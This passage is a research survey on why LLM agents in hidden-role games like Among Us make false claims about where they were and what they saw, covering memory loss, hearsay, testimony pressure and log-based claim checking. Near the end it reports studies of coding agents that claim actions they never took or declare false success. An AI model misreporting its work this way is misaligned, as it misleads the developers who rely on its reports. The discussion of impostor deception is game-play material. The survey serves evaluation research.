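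Mao and Perrault call this "spatial hallucination", meaning a decision the model makes without verifying its preconditions. QUACK uses the same term for a false statement, and the cleaning agent made none. The agent may not have been reasoning about direction at all. It fired in 95.8% of calls and did nothing in the rest, and it kept firing when no dirt was in view. Perhaps it defaulted to the action whose name sounded most like cleaning. Asking it separately which way it was facing would help to show whether it failed to read the prompt or read it but failed to use it.

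Qwen3-4B is far weaker than the models in QUACK, so its behaviour is poor evidence about theirs. But it shows that a correct fact in the prompt can fail to affect what the model does. The equivalent in a meeting would be a crew member who misreports a correct memory. Mao and Perrault's remedy was to have the model pick a goal from a short menu of feasible options and let ordinary code work out the route and which way to face.

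## What memory loses, and how hearsay becomes a sighting

Most of what a crew member says at a meeting is about rooms it has already left, so the agent relies on its notes. A detail reaches the meeting intact only if the agent or its harness writes it down (storage), every later rewrite of the notes preserves it (summary), and the model finds it among the other notes when speaking (retrieval).

Each step can add things as well as lose them. Suppose Bob is in Security with Diana at tick 3 and sees her leave toward Weapons. If he stores only "tick 3: Security", his note omits Diana. If a later summary rewrites the note as "Diana: Security, then Weapons", it records an arrival that Bob never saw. If the note is accurate but he retrieves the line about Eve instead, he puts the wrong player in Security.

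When the notes have a gap, Bob can say that he doesn't remember. He makes a false claim when he instead fills the gap with something plausible. A test of memory therefore has to measure how often an agent invents an answer as well as how much information it has lost.

### What never gets written down

*Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot that walks through two to seven rooms of a house and then answers multiple-choice questions about the trip. A vision-language model describes each picture the robot takes, and software merges the descriptions into a scene graph, a record of the rooms, the objects in each and the times the robot saw them. The simulator provides the true contents of each view, so the researchers could score the scene graph as well as the answers.

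On 200 test routes, the model listed only about half of the kinds of object in view, and about a third of the kinds it listed weren't there. The finished record contained 45.5% of the true object-room pairs. Some of the errors were systematic. For example, the model listed a chair in about twice as many pictures as showed one. The record had the right number of rooms for 199 of the 200 routes, but the software took the door crossings from the simulator, so the model didn't have to detect them.

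Giving the answering model even this patchy record as text raised accuracy from 64.8% to 75.9% overall, and by 30.1 points on questions about the route, such as which of two objects the robot saw first. The model received no pictures while answering, so the gain came from the record.

QUACK's agents have an easier task at this step because they need to record a few named players rather than a houseful of furniture, and a text summary lists who is in the room. Storage may still fail, but it is unlikely to lose half of the important details.

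### Free-form notes and fixed slots

The AmongUs-X thesis has the most direct comparison of ways to keep notes in a hidden-role game. Its simulator builds on the text game of Chi and colleagues and on a later sandbox for studying deception. At each timestep, an agent occupies one room and sees only the players in it. Tasks keep a player in place for two or three timesteps, and an impostor must wait three timesteps between kills. If a player kills someone or uses a vent in an agent's line of sight, the simulator labels the event a confirmed sighting. Each meeting has three rounds, and every survivor speaks once per round.

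In the older simulator, agents kept a free-form passage called a condensed memory. Mirakhor found that they routinely mentioned rooms they had never visited, and that these mistakes then affected accusations and votes. AmongUs-X replaces the passage with a "World State Ledger" of at most 80 words, which the model fills in at the end of every action turn. The simulator parses the ledger, stores it and puts it back into later prompts. A crew member's ledger has five slots:

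- the room the agent is in now, and the players it sees there
- a log of the rooms it has visited since the last meeting, with timesteps
- a suspicion score for each other player, based on whether their route, their task progress and their distance from bodies make sense
- its current task, and the room where it must do it
- any kill or use of a vent that the simulator has confirmed it saw

Impostors have the first four slots but replace the last one with a cover story, a player to frame and a planned victim.

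The first of these slots holds only the players in the room at the current timestep, and the movement log holds only rooms. Once Bob has left Security, his ledger has no slot meant for the fact that Diana was there with him. AmongUs-X keeps that fact in a second record, called Hard Memory, which lists the room the agent occupied at each timestep and who else was there. The simulator verifies this record, so it should be correct even when the model's own notes are wrong.

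Mirakhor compared the full system with two weaker versions and separately tested it with and without a speech filter that rejects impossible statements before other players hear them. The table combines the results of both tests. "Parroting" means repeating what earlier speakers said.

| Version | Hallucination | Parroting |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Free-form summary | 64.5% | 24.6% |
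| Full AmongUs-X system | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| Full system with the speech filter off | 26.3% | 24.9% |

Agents with a free-form summary hallucinated about as often as agents with no memory, but they parroted less. The summary apparently gave them more of their own to say without making what they said more accurate.

Mirakhor credits the ledger with the fall from 64.5% to 7.8%, but the speech filter may explain part of it. The full system reached 7.8% with the filter on, and the thesis doesn't specify whether the two weaker versions also had it. The parroting figures suggest that they didn't, because agents with free-form summaries parroted almost exactly as often as agents in the full system with the filter off. If so, the fair comparison for structured memory is 64.5% against 26.3%, and the better memory would account for about 38 points of the fall and the filter for about 18.

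It is also unclear what the percentages count. In the text, Mirakhor gives the rates "per meeting", but the chart for the filter test labels the same 7.8% as a rate per utterance. These are very different claims. In the smallest game, three crew members typically survive to the first meeting and each speaks three times. If 7.8% of their nine utterances contain a hallucination, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in the meeting is

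$$1 - (1 - 0.078)^9 \approx 52\%.$$

Mirakhor probably measured the rate per utterance, since the chart's label is the more specific of the two. The thesis doesn't state the counting rule either, although its discussion suggests that the main error was mentioning rooms the speaker had never visited. QUACK counts separate claims and checks what each one asserts, so its 15.1% isn't comparable with Mirakhor's 7.8%.

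Mirakhor's account of the memory comparison omits the name of the model that played, the number of games and any error bars. The benchmark's models range from a three-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and a small model might gain far more from fixed slots than a large one.

Despite these problems, the 26.3% is informative. If those agents' prompts still contained the verified record of where they had been, about a quarter of their utterances included a hallucination anyway. Those would be misreports, which a better memory can't prevent.

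### Searching the notes

An agent that plays for hundreds of steps can't always keep its whole history in the prompt. It may instead save each step in a database and look up the few entries that seem relevant. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements in a text adventure lasting up to 500 steps. Afterwards, each agent answered multiple-choice questions about its own game, such as which areas it had visited, what it had dropped and which of two actions came first. These are the results for GPT-5.

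| Memory | Correct answers about its own game | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 91.8% | 51,857 |
| Search over saved steps | 70.9% | 2,051 |
| Last five steps only | 58.7% | 2,363 |
| Mem0 | 23.3% | 1,115 |
| None | 20.8% | 1,062 |

Mem0 is a commercial-style memory module that extracts facts it rates as important and merges them into a compact store. In this game, GPT-5 did hardly better with Mem0 than with no memory. Free-form summaries in AmongUs-X had a similar result. In both cases, the system decides what to keep before anyone has asked a question, when a detail such as who was in a corridor at step 40 is unlikely to look important.

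The scores in the middle rows of the table are much less certain. When Zhang and colleagues ran the search-based agent three times, it scored 61.4%, 70.9% and 84.0%. Agents that kept the last 10 and 20 steps scored 36.6% and 37.6%, both worse than the agent that kept only five. One reason may be that each agent answers questions about its own game, and some agents do very little, which makes their games easier to remember. In the run that scored 84.0%, the agent acquired only three of the game's 83 kinds of object and had the least varied actions of the three runs. The gap between the full history and Mem0 is too large for this variation to explain, but a gap of 10 or 15 points is not.

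Zhang and colleagues also describe "episodic hallucination", in which an agent's internal account of the game differs from what happened. They saw agents lose track of objects they had already located, and sometimes look elsewhere for an object that was in the same room. They inferred this from the agents' actions and give no rate for it. Their agents never had to tell anyone what had happened, so the study can't show how often such an error would lead to a false statement.

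### With the whole history in the prompt

Keeping everything in memory does not remove the errors. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also questioned agents about their own games, but its questions were harder and not multiple-choice. The agents played 15 text adventures and Crafter, a survival game with pictures, for up to 200 steps. A program then wrote about 80 questions on each run and worked out the answers from the game's internal state.

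GPT-5.1 answered with the complete record of its run in the prompt. Li and colleagues also had 11 people play the text games and answer questions about their own runs twice, first from memory (closed-book) and then with the log (open-book).

| Type of question | GPT-5.1 with full history, text games | GPT-5.1 with full history, visual game | People, open-book, text games | People, closed-book, text games |
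|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 76.7% | 63.0% | 80.6% | 14.1% |
| Several linked facts | 35.7% | 36.5% | 59.4% | 9.8% |
| Spatial | 34.5% | 17.6% | 54.9% | 16.5% |
| Order of events | 54.1% | 43.7% | 76.0% | 49.1% |
| Events that never happened | 46.9% | 74.7% | 74.3% | 41.8% |
| All questions | 49.7% | 43.8% | 65.6% | 23.2% |

The spatial questions are harder than "Where were you at tick 5?", so the low scores on them may not explain QUACK's false claims. One question is about the direction of the nearest lake at step 103, and another requires a path from the player's position to the nearest coal. A simple location claim is closer to the single-fact questions, which GPT-5.1 got wrong about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.1 is also older than the GPT-5.5 in QUACK.

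The open-book scores are the fair comparison for GPT-5.1, because both the people and the model had the record. People did better overall, even with only 60 seconds per question, and their score rose to 71.6% with 180 seconds. In the visual game, which only three people played, they scored 59.2% open-book and 15.8% closed-book. Without the log, people failed largely because they pressed the interface's "cannot remember" button instead of answering.

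GPT-5.1's score on questions about events that never happened is more worrying for testimony. One such question might ask when the player first collected a diamond in a game in which they never did. In the text games, GPT-5.1 got more than half of these questions wrong, although it had the whole log and could have said that the question had no answer. Questions at a meeting can also have a false premise. An agent asked "When did you see Diana in Weapons?" may give a time even if it never saw her there.

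Three of the recurring errors that Li and colleagues found by hand would also produce false claims in a meeting. Sometimes the agent missed the one step on which the answer depended. Sometimes it confused attempts with results, for example by counting each chop at a tree instead of each time it got wood. A crew member that decided to go to Medbay but never arrived could similarly claim to have been there. Sometimes the agent wrote down the right value in its reasoning but then gave a different answer, which is a misreport in the strict sense.

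### What memory modules change

Li and colleagues then gave the same models separate memory modules, with mixed results. In the text games, GPT-5.1 scored 49.7% with its plain history and 49.9% with A-MEM, a module that links notes to one another. It scored 48.8% with LangMem and 36.3% with Mem0. A-MEM helped two open models more, raising Qwen2.5-32B from 40.8% to 51.4% and Qwen3-32B from 44.9% to 51.9%. In the visual game, A-MEM slightly lowered GPT-5.1's score.

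The averages don't show how much the kinds of mistake changed. With Mem0, GPT-5.1's score on events that never happened rose from 46.9% to 92.1%, while its score on single facts fell from 76.7% to 43.4%. One would expect this from an agent that finds little in its notes and often declines to answer, since it invents less but also fails to report things that did happen. LangMem and A-MEM had a milder version of the same effect, but also raised the spatial score, to 48.1% and 46.0% respectively.

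A QUACK-style error rate would reward this trade, because it divides false claims by all checkable claims and doesn't penalise silence. An agent that made two safe statements per meeting would score well and tell its crewmates almost nothing. Comparisons of memory systems by hallucination rate should therefore also count the true claims each system produces.

Most of these modules were built for conversations. They improved answers about time by 16.7 to 34.9 points on LoCoMo, a test that asks about long dialogues, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the order of events by 7.1 to 13.9 points on the agents' own games. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to compressed notes blurring the exact order of steps. If the same holds in a hidden-role game, such a module might preserve what players said better than what the agent saw, which would make hearsay a larger share of the agent's memory.

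### Longer runs

EMemBench also has the best evidence so far on whether longer games make agents less accurate about their own past. Li and colleagues compared runs that ended early with runs that reached the 200-step limit.

| Memory module | Accuracy in runs under 200 steps | Accuracy in runs that reached 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 44.4% | 29.2% |
| A-MEM | 52.6% | 47.5% |
| LangMem | 56.9% | 46.9% |

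All three modules were less accurate in the long runs. Run lengths vary far more here than in QUACK, so this comparison is more informative than the one between QUACK's nine pairings of models.

For Mem0, Li and colleagues report a correlation of −0.864 between accuracy and run length, with a p-value of 0.012. Those two numbers imply only about seven data points, which fits with the researchers averaging all the 200-step runs into one point. The correlation also doesn't establish that longer runs reduce accuracy, because nobody assigned runs to be short or long. A run ends early when the player dies, wins or triggers some other ending, and some games end sooner than others. If the shorter games are also simpler, their questions will be easier for reasons unrelated to length.

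Li and colleagues also restricted the questions to the first 50 steps and recalculated the answers. In the visual game, accuracy improved substantially on questions about patterns, but questions about events that never happened became harder, as did some that combined several pieces of evidence. If only the length of the period mattered, every type of question should have become easier, but the restriction also gave the agent one more condition to apply.

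These results make it plausible that an agent questioned after 200 steps will be less accurate than one questioned after 50. They don't explain why QUACK's crews were wrong so often after 14 ticks. Each rewriting of a summary does give a detail another chance to disappear, so length could matter even over short games. If each rewriting preserves a detail with probability 0.98, a sighting from tick 3 has a chance of

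$$0.98^{15} \approx 74\%$$

of surviving until a meeting at tick 18, assuming that the agent rewrites its notes every tick. The 0.98 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured this probability for any of the agents discussed here.

### A record that the model doesn't use

A correct record can be in the model's input and still have no influence on what it says. Garg and colleagues tested for this by giving the model the record of a different trip and counting how many answers changed. If the model relies on its record, the wrong record should change many answers and make them worse.

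The model first received both the text version and a version of the graph encoded as extra input vectors. Swapping the encoded graph changed 12 of 800 answers, while rerunning the same test without a swap changed 9 to 12. Swapping the text lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. The model was using the text and ignoring the encoded graph, which its accuracy alone would not have shown. Without the text, a graph compressed into the standard format raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, which was within the noise. Giving each room and object its own input vector worked better, raising accuracy on questions about the route by 8.3 points.

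These results come from one fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters, so they don't show that larger models ignore their notes. The text result is reassuring for QUACK and AmongUs-X, whose agents also get their memory as text. An experimenter could still easily try the swap there, by replacing a crew member's running memory with another player's just before a meeting. If the agent's claims then followed the other player's route, it would be relying on its notes, and its errors would probably come from them. If the claims hardly changed, the agent would be basing them on something else, such as the discussion.

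### How hearsay becomes a sighting

The model receives the discussion as text, in the same prompt as the agent's own notes. "Alice: I saw Diana in Weapons" and "Tick 5: Diana in Weapons" differ by just a few words, and those words are the only evidence of who saw Diana. If a summary drops them, the agent can no longer tell whether it saw Diana itself or heard about her from Alice.

| Moment | What the text contains |
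|---|---|
| Alice speaks at the first meeting | "Alice: I saw Diana in Weapons around tick 5." |
| Bob rewrites his notes afterwards | "I was in Security, then Electrical. Diana was in Weapons at tick 5." |
| Bob speaks at the next meeting | "I saw Diana in Weapons around tick 5." |

The middle line may be true. Bob's error is in the last line, where he attributes the claim to a witness though he no longer has a record of where it came from.

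This path needs two meetings, but GPT-5.5's games in QUACK averaged barely more than one, so most hearsay there must spread within a single meeting. A crew member can claim an earlier speaker's sighting as its own even if its notes were never rewritten, as may have happened with the story about Diana leaving Security.

Repeated hearsay also makes a claim look better supported than it is. Imagine a listener who starts with no opinion about whether Diana was in Weapons and assumes that any sighting is correct 85% of the time. After Alice's report, the listener should put the probability at 85%. If Bob then reports the same sighting and the listener treats it as independent, the probability becomes

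$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 97\%.$$

But Bob's report contains nothing new, so the right answer is still 85%. If Alice is the impostor, Bob's honest mistake has made her lie much more convincing.

AmongUs-X tries to prevent this by keeping two separate records in every prompt. Hard Memory contains what the agent itself could see. Social Memory contains the meeting transcript, with each speaker named and every statement marked as unverified hearsay. Under the prompt's rules, the agent can claim to have been in a room, or to have seen someone there, only if the room appears in its Hard Memory. It can deny that someone was in a room only if it was in that room at the time.

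Mirakhor reports that crew members presented hearsay as their own observation in 2.8% of utterances with the speech filter off and 0.4% with it on. The overall hallucination rate with the filter off was 26.3%. If that rate includes the hearsay cases, they made up only about a tenth of the hallucinations.

However, the filter test doesn't show how well separating the two records works, because both conditions seem to have kept them separate. The thesis has no result for agents whose own observations were mixed with hearsay, and their rate could be much higher than 2.8%. QUACK's agents may be closer to that case, because their running memory includes both their own encounters and transcripts of earlier meetings.

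The separation is also incomplete, because the suspicion scores in the ledger draw on both the agent's own observations and the meeting transcript. If Alice accuses Charlie and Bob raises Charlie's score, the score stays in Bob's notes with no record that it came from Alice. Bob can no longer quote her as a witness, but he may vote as though he had seen something himself.

### Notices that contradict what the agent saw

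Keeping hearsay separate helps only if the agent gives its own observations more weight. HalluWorld tests this in its tile worlds. In some of the harder levels on cause and effect, a notice board contradicts what the agent has seen, and other levels have signposts that are not always reliable. HalluWorld treats the agent's own observations as correct, so a model that follows a false notice counts as having hallucinated. Liu and colleagues found that models "consistently rely on environmental testimony over direct observation".

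An agent can therefore have the correct information, attributed to the correct source, and still repeat wrong information. HalluWorld's high error rates on predicting consequences may also come partly from agents believing a notice, rather than from failing to work out what a fire or flood would do.

Models may be less likely to believe a fellow player such as Alice than a notice board. Signs in games are usually there to help, and models have seen many examples of instructions that they should follow, whereas players in a hidden-role game know that somebody at the meeting is lying. But most speakers at a QUACK meeting are copies of the same model with the same goal, and they speak in a style that the listener would use, so the listener may be more likely to believe them. A direct test would have a player make a false statement about a room that the listener had just been in, and then ask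 the listener what it saw there.

### Pressure to testify

Some false claims may come less from the agent's memory than from its instructions. In QUACK, for example, early speakers are told to give a full account of their route and encounters. An agent whose notes cover only part of this can either leave gaps and look evasive, or fill them in. Filling them in makes the account complete, as instructed, and the agent gets no immediate sign that part of it is wrong.

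In AmongUs-X, the first round of each meeting is called Testimony, and players must similarly report where they have been and what they witnessed, in two to four sentences and without accusing anyone. But the simulator also assigns each speaker a role based on its evidence. A speaker without strong evidence becomes a "Bystander" and mainly reports its own movements, so it has less reason to produce a sighting.

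Some evidence suggests that models can recognise a gap when declining is an explicit option. In HalluWorld's tile worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on only 0.1% of the questions testing whether it can tell when the evidence is insufficient. If the same model misstates its whereabouts in QUACK, the demand for a full account could be part of the reason. But models don't show this ability in every task. Liu and colleagues found that models had trouble deciding when to decline in tasks based on long computer logs, and GPT-5.1 accepted many false premises in EMemBench despite being able to reject them.

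The available comparisons don't isolate the effect of the instruction. All three models in QUACK's main experiment had the same prompts, so we can't tell how much of its 15.1% came from memory errors and how much from the instruction. Mirakhor compared AmongUs-X meetings with and without the three-round procedure, which includes the Testimony round. But the procedure changed the whole structure of the debate, and the thesis reports the effect on votes, not on false claims. Crews identified impostors more accurately with the procedure (76.2% against 54.5%), so orderly requests for testimony may well be useful even if they also cause some errors.

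QUACK's existing logs could help narrow down the question. Speaking order at a meeting is random after the first speaker, so any systematic difference between early and late speeches among the others must come from the order itself. If later speakers made more errors, that would suggest they were picking up claims from the discussion. The test can't fully separate hearsay from pressure, because the instructions ask early speakers for a complete account. Pressure would raise errors among early speakers and hearsay would raise them among later ones, so the two effects might cancel out.

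A cleaner experiment would rerun the same seeds with one sentence changed to tell crew members to report only what their notes support and to say when they don't remember. The researchers would need to count true claims as well as false ones. If the false claims fell by half and the true ones hardly changed, the original instruction would be causing many of the errors, but if both fell together, the agents would just be making fewer claims.

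## Why win rates do not reveal these errors

Most benchmarks built on hidden-role games score agents with outcome metrics, which depend only on how each game ended. These are usually win rates and ratings calculated from them. Several things must happen before a false claim about an agent's whereabouts can affect who wins, so agents that make such claims may not lose more often.

### From a false sighting to a lost game

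A false sighting can affect who wins only if it changes enough votes to change whom the players eject. The game must also still be undecided, because finished tasks or enough kills can decide it without another vote.

Suppose Charlie, the impostor, has killed Diana in Weapons, which leaves five players to vote. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and nobody leaves if there is a tie. Bob, an honest crew member, wrongly says he saw Eve follow Diana out of Security and votes for Eve instead of Charlie. Nobody else changes their vote.

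| Evidence against Charlie | Votes without Bob's error | Votes with Bob's error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Frank both saw Charlie leave Weapons | Charlie 4, Eve 1 | Charlie 3, Eve 2 | Charlie leaves either way |
| Only Alice saw Charlie, and Frank doubts her | Charlie 3, Eve 2 | Charlie 2, Eve 3 | Eve leaves instead of Charlie |

Bob makes the same false statement in both cases and it moves the same single vote. If an error moves $k$ votes from the leading suspect to the runner-up, it reverses a lead of $m$ votes only when

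$$2k > m.$$

Even after the crew ejects Eve, Charlie faces three crew members and needs two more kills to win. The crew can still finish its tasks or find Charlie at a later meeting.

An error can also help the crew. If Bob had falsely claimed to have seen Charlie in Weapons, he would have pushed the vote toward the right player. The claim would count as an error when checked against the event log, but it would tend to raise the crew's win rate.

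Votes decide most of these games. On average, QUACK's crews had finished only 41% to 60% of their tasks when the game ended. Across the nine pairings of models, the crew's win rate rose with the share of ejections that removed the impostor (correlation of about 0.88). Mirakhor found that crews in AmongUs-X win almost entirely by identifying the impostor and voting it out. A false claim that does not affect the result has therefore usually failed to change who was ejected.

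Some evidence suggests that false claims affect votes. In Mirakhor's comparison of memory systems, the full AmongUs-X system had about an eighth as many hallucinations as the weaker versions. It also had fewer "false fires" (apparently ejections of innocent players), with 0.17 per game against 0.27 to 0.33, a reduction of less than half. Its agents also repeated one another less, which may explain part of the improvement.

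### Thirty results or 1,800 statements

Thirty games produce 30 win-or-loss results but roughly 1,800 extracted claims, at about 60 per game.

For a single pairing of models, Yuan and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for the crew's win rate that is 17 to 33 percentage points wide. With GPT-5.5 in every seat, for example, the crew won 76.7% of its games, with an interval from 60.0% to 90.0%. The intervals from the same games for false location and sighting claims are only 6 to 10 points wide.

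The figure of 1,800 overstates the advantage. It includes accusations, the impostor's claims, and claims that can't be checked against the log. A speaker who misremembers one room may also get several claims wrong. The interval for the error rate in GPT-5.5's games is about as wide as 350 independent claims would give, but 350 is still more than ten times the number of results.

Comparing crews by win rate takes far more games than these studies usually run. A researcher would need around 600 games per crew to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a crew that wins 81.1% of its games from one that wins 74.4%, but QUACK has 90 per crew.

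Other studies of hidden-role games have run into similar problems. Because outcomes in Werewolf vary so much, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) measures how often an agent's top suspect really is a werewolf, as well as the win rate. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a live competition between agents, rankings in Secret Mafia depended mostly on which agents survived errors, not on strategic skill. More games would narrow the intervals around the win rates, but win rates still wouldn't measure what agents say.

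### Similar win rates, different error rates

Each of QUACK's three models played 90 games as the crew. "Correct votes" is the share of the crew's votes, excluding abstentions, that went to the impostor.

| Crew | Games won (95% interval) | Correct votes | False location and sighting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% (73.3 to 87.8) | 79.6% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% (66.7 to 82.2) | 67.3% | 11.5% |
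| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% (61.1 to 81.1) | 71.1% | 17.3% |

GPT-5.5's crews won the most games, although their claims were wrong about 40% more often than those of Claude's crews. GPT-5.5's crews also voted more accurately, which may have made up for the errors. But the gap in win rate between GPT-5.5 and Claude is about 1.2 times its standard error, so their crews may be equally good at winning.

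A fairer comparison uses the same impostor. With Claude as the impostor, GPT-5.5's crew won 28 of 30 games and Claude's crew won 27, so their results were almost identical. But GPT-5.5's crew got 19.1% of its checkable claims wrong, compared with 10.3% for Claude's crew, and the intervals for these two error rates don't overlap.

The opponent can greatly change a crew's win rate without much changing its error rate. GPT-5.5's crew won 93.3% of its games against Claude and 73.3% against Gemini, with error rates of 19.1% and 17.6%.

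When Yuan and colleagues removed the images from the test, GPT-5.5's error rate rose by five points, but its crew won 24 games instead of 23. Both changes may be noise. Still, a developer who tracked only wins would have had no reason to check what the agents were saying.

One example is enough to show that a crew can win often while making many false claims, but three models are too few to show that winning and accuracy are unrelated. Even if they were unrelated, three random points would have a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, about 29% of the time.

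Across all nine pairings, the correlation between win rate and error rate is about 0.17, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.56 to 0.75, and the pairings aren't independent because they share models. Crews may well lose some games because of false claims, but QUACK is too small to measure how many.

### What the ratings in AmongUs-X follow

AmongUs-X has many more models. It tested 21 in self-play, where one model fills every seat, and 20 of these also played against one another. Of the 8,718 games in total, only the 6,798 between different models contribute to the correlations with ratings.

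Mirakhor rated each model separately as crew and as impostor. If a model wins a share $p$ of its games in a role, its rating in that role is

$$\rho = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The thesis compares these ratings with what agents believed and said. Before and after each discussion, each agent gave a probability that every other player was an impostor. A crew member's detection skill is one minus the average squared gap between those probabilities and the truth. An impostor counts as deceiving successfully if the discussion lowers the crew's suspicion of it.

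Mirakhor also tried two standard rating systems, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, which account for the opponents each model faced. The table shows how each measure correlates with each kind of rating.

| Measure | Win-rate rating | Bradley–Terry | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew: detection skill | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Crew: agreement between claimed and visited rooms | 0.42 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| Impostor: lowering suspicion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
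| Impostor: kills and survival combined | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Crew ratings based on win rates closely track detection skill, so outcome metrics do measure something useful. The other two rating systems track it much less closely.

Across 20 models, impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deception (0.22). The 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, which is too wide to support Mirakhor's conclusion that this is a fundamental limit of any rating based only on wins and losses. The models also showed little deception for the ratings to reflect. In self-play, discussion raised the crew's suspicion of the impostor, on average, for all 21 models.

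Self-play seems to give the opposite result, with a correlation of 0.65 between impostor wins and deception, although a caption in the thesis calls the relationship "essentially flat". But in self-play the same model plays both the impostor and the crew, so being bad at detecting impostors raises a model's win rate as the impostor. Llama-3.2-3B won 60% of its self-play games as the impostor, more than any other model, and its crews had the lowest detection skill.

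The agreement between claimed and visited rooms, which runs from 0 to 1, is the measure closest to QUACK's error rate. It does not separate winning crews from losing ones. Its correlation with crew wins is −0.29 in self-play. In games between different models, the correlation can be clearly positive or about zero, depending on the rating system.

| Crew | Games won | Agreement between claimed and visited rooms |
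|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.7% | 0.622 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 0.517 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking | 83.3% | 0.476 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 0.592 |

Qwen3-8B had the highest agreement of all 21 models but won fewer games than most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking had the lowest agreement and won five games in six.

The rules of the game affect win rates far more. Crews of five facing one impostor won 92.3% of their games, and crews of four facing two impostors won 45.6%, though their agreement scores were almost the same (0.586 and 0.581). In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played each other in both roles, the crew side won more often whichever model played it.

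However, these results don't show that false claims are harmless. The agreement score also falls when a player truthfully names only some of the rooms it visited, so it partly measures how complete an account is. In the games between different models, the simulator's speech filter made agents rewrite their speech in roughly 6% to 9% of meeting turns, and a claim the filter removed could not change a vote.

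### Winning without knowing the coordinates

An agent can also act well on information it can't report correctly. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested four small Qwen3 models on maze games with grids from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10 cells. The models received the whole grid as text at every step, so they didn't need to remember anything.

The researchers first placed the character on random empty cells and asked each model for the character's coordinates and next move. Each model answered 300 questions, half of them in a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length before answering. The larger models did better, but the results were poor overall, and the smallest model failed completely.

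The models then played the games. With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter model won 70% of its runs, the 4-billion model 54% and the 1.7-billion model 47%. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, won none. Jiwatode and colleagues write that poor positioning "did not universally translate to failure in gameplay". They suggest that the agents navigate by what is near them rather than by an exact position on the grid. For example, an agent can avoid a wall on its left without identifying its own position as row 4, column 7.

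The study by Jiwatode and colleagues shows that a respectable win rate doesn't guarantee that an agent can correctly state where it is, even when it has been given the answer. Winning and reporting location are still related, since the larger models were better at both, and the researchers think that poor positioning probably contributed to the losses. Naming an exact cell is also harder than naming a room, because an answer that is one cell off counts as wrong.

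### Why the errors matter anyway

Someone who only wants an agent that wins could reasonably ignore these errors. GPT-5.5's crew won 28 of its 30 games against Claude even though nearly a fifth of its checkable claims were wrong, so correcting all of them could have added at most two wins.

But outside games, people often rely on the report. A developer who gives a task to a coding agent usually reads the agent's summary when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding-agent sessions. The summaries mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader could reconstruct roughly 20% of the logged actions from the summary alone. Both figures were about the same whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work.

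Those are omissions, but agents also make false reports about their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) discusses agents' claims about actions they never performed, which resemble a crew member's claim to have been in a room it never entered. It describes earlier research that found such claims through developers' corrections and complaints. That method has a weakness similar to that of a win rate, because it misses false reports that nobody noticed.

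*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't. If users believe the agent, they have no reason to check. The paper's data come from a benchmark that checks whether the task is complete without relying on what the agent says.

A task can also end in the right state even though the agent broke rules or misinformed the user. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore checks whether the agent informed the user correctly and whether its statements match the data it had seen. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that this approach found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of a benchmark's reported successes. These violations include policy breaches, so the figure isn't a rate of false statements.

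Reports also influence what people ask for next. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests this by comparing the instructions that follow from an agent's report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are added. In a game, Bob's crewmates can contradict or outvote him, but a developer often has only the agent's account, so one false statement in it may cause a wrong decision.

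## Checking a statement against the event log, step by step

A program that knows where every player was at every tick can check most claims about place by looking them up. The difficulty is in rebuilding those positions and in turning a speech into claims precise enough to look up. QUACK's procedure has six steps:

1. Replay the event log to work out which room each player was in at every tick.
2. Have a language model split each meeting speech into separate claims, each with a type, a subject, a room and a phrase about time.
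3. Convert the time phrase into a window, meaning a range of ticks.
4. Test the claim against the players' positions in that window.
5. Assign one of five verdicts: true, false, wrong room, near miss or unverifiable.
6. For each game, divide the crew's wrong location and sighting claims by all those that the log can settle.

Only step 2, claim extraction, needs a model. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which took about 11,600 tokens per game, roughly 4% of the number used to play the game. Ordinary code does the rest. A person who checked 200 claims and their verdicts found one error. The software saves the extracted claims, so a second run starts from the same list. It also saves the evidence behind each verdict, so anyone can look up why a claim failed.

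### Rebuilding where everyone was

QUACK's log starts with each player's role and first room, then records events rather than positions. When Alice sets off down a long corridor from Cafeteria to Weapons, the engine logs both rooms and the number of ticks left in her walk. It logs nothing when she arrives, so the program has to work out from the tick count when she gets there.

Meetings complicate this because they cancel every journey in progress. If someone reports a body while Alice is in the corridor, she never gets to Weapons, and a program that missed the cancellation would wrongly place her there. After the vote, if the game continues, the engine removes the bodies and moves the survivors to random rooms. It logs this relocation explicitly because a program that missed it would start Alice's next route from the wrong place.

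A death ends a player's movements, but the program still has to track the body, because survivors can see it until the next meeting. The program must also follow the order of events within a tick. Suppose Alice leaves Weapons at tick 6 and Charlie kills Eve there later in the same tick. Both events have the same room and tick number in the log, so only the order of the lines shows that Alice didn't see the murder.

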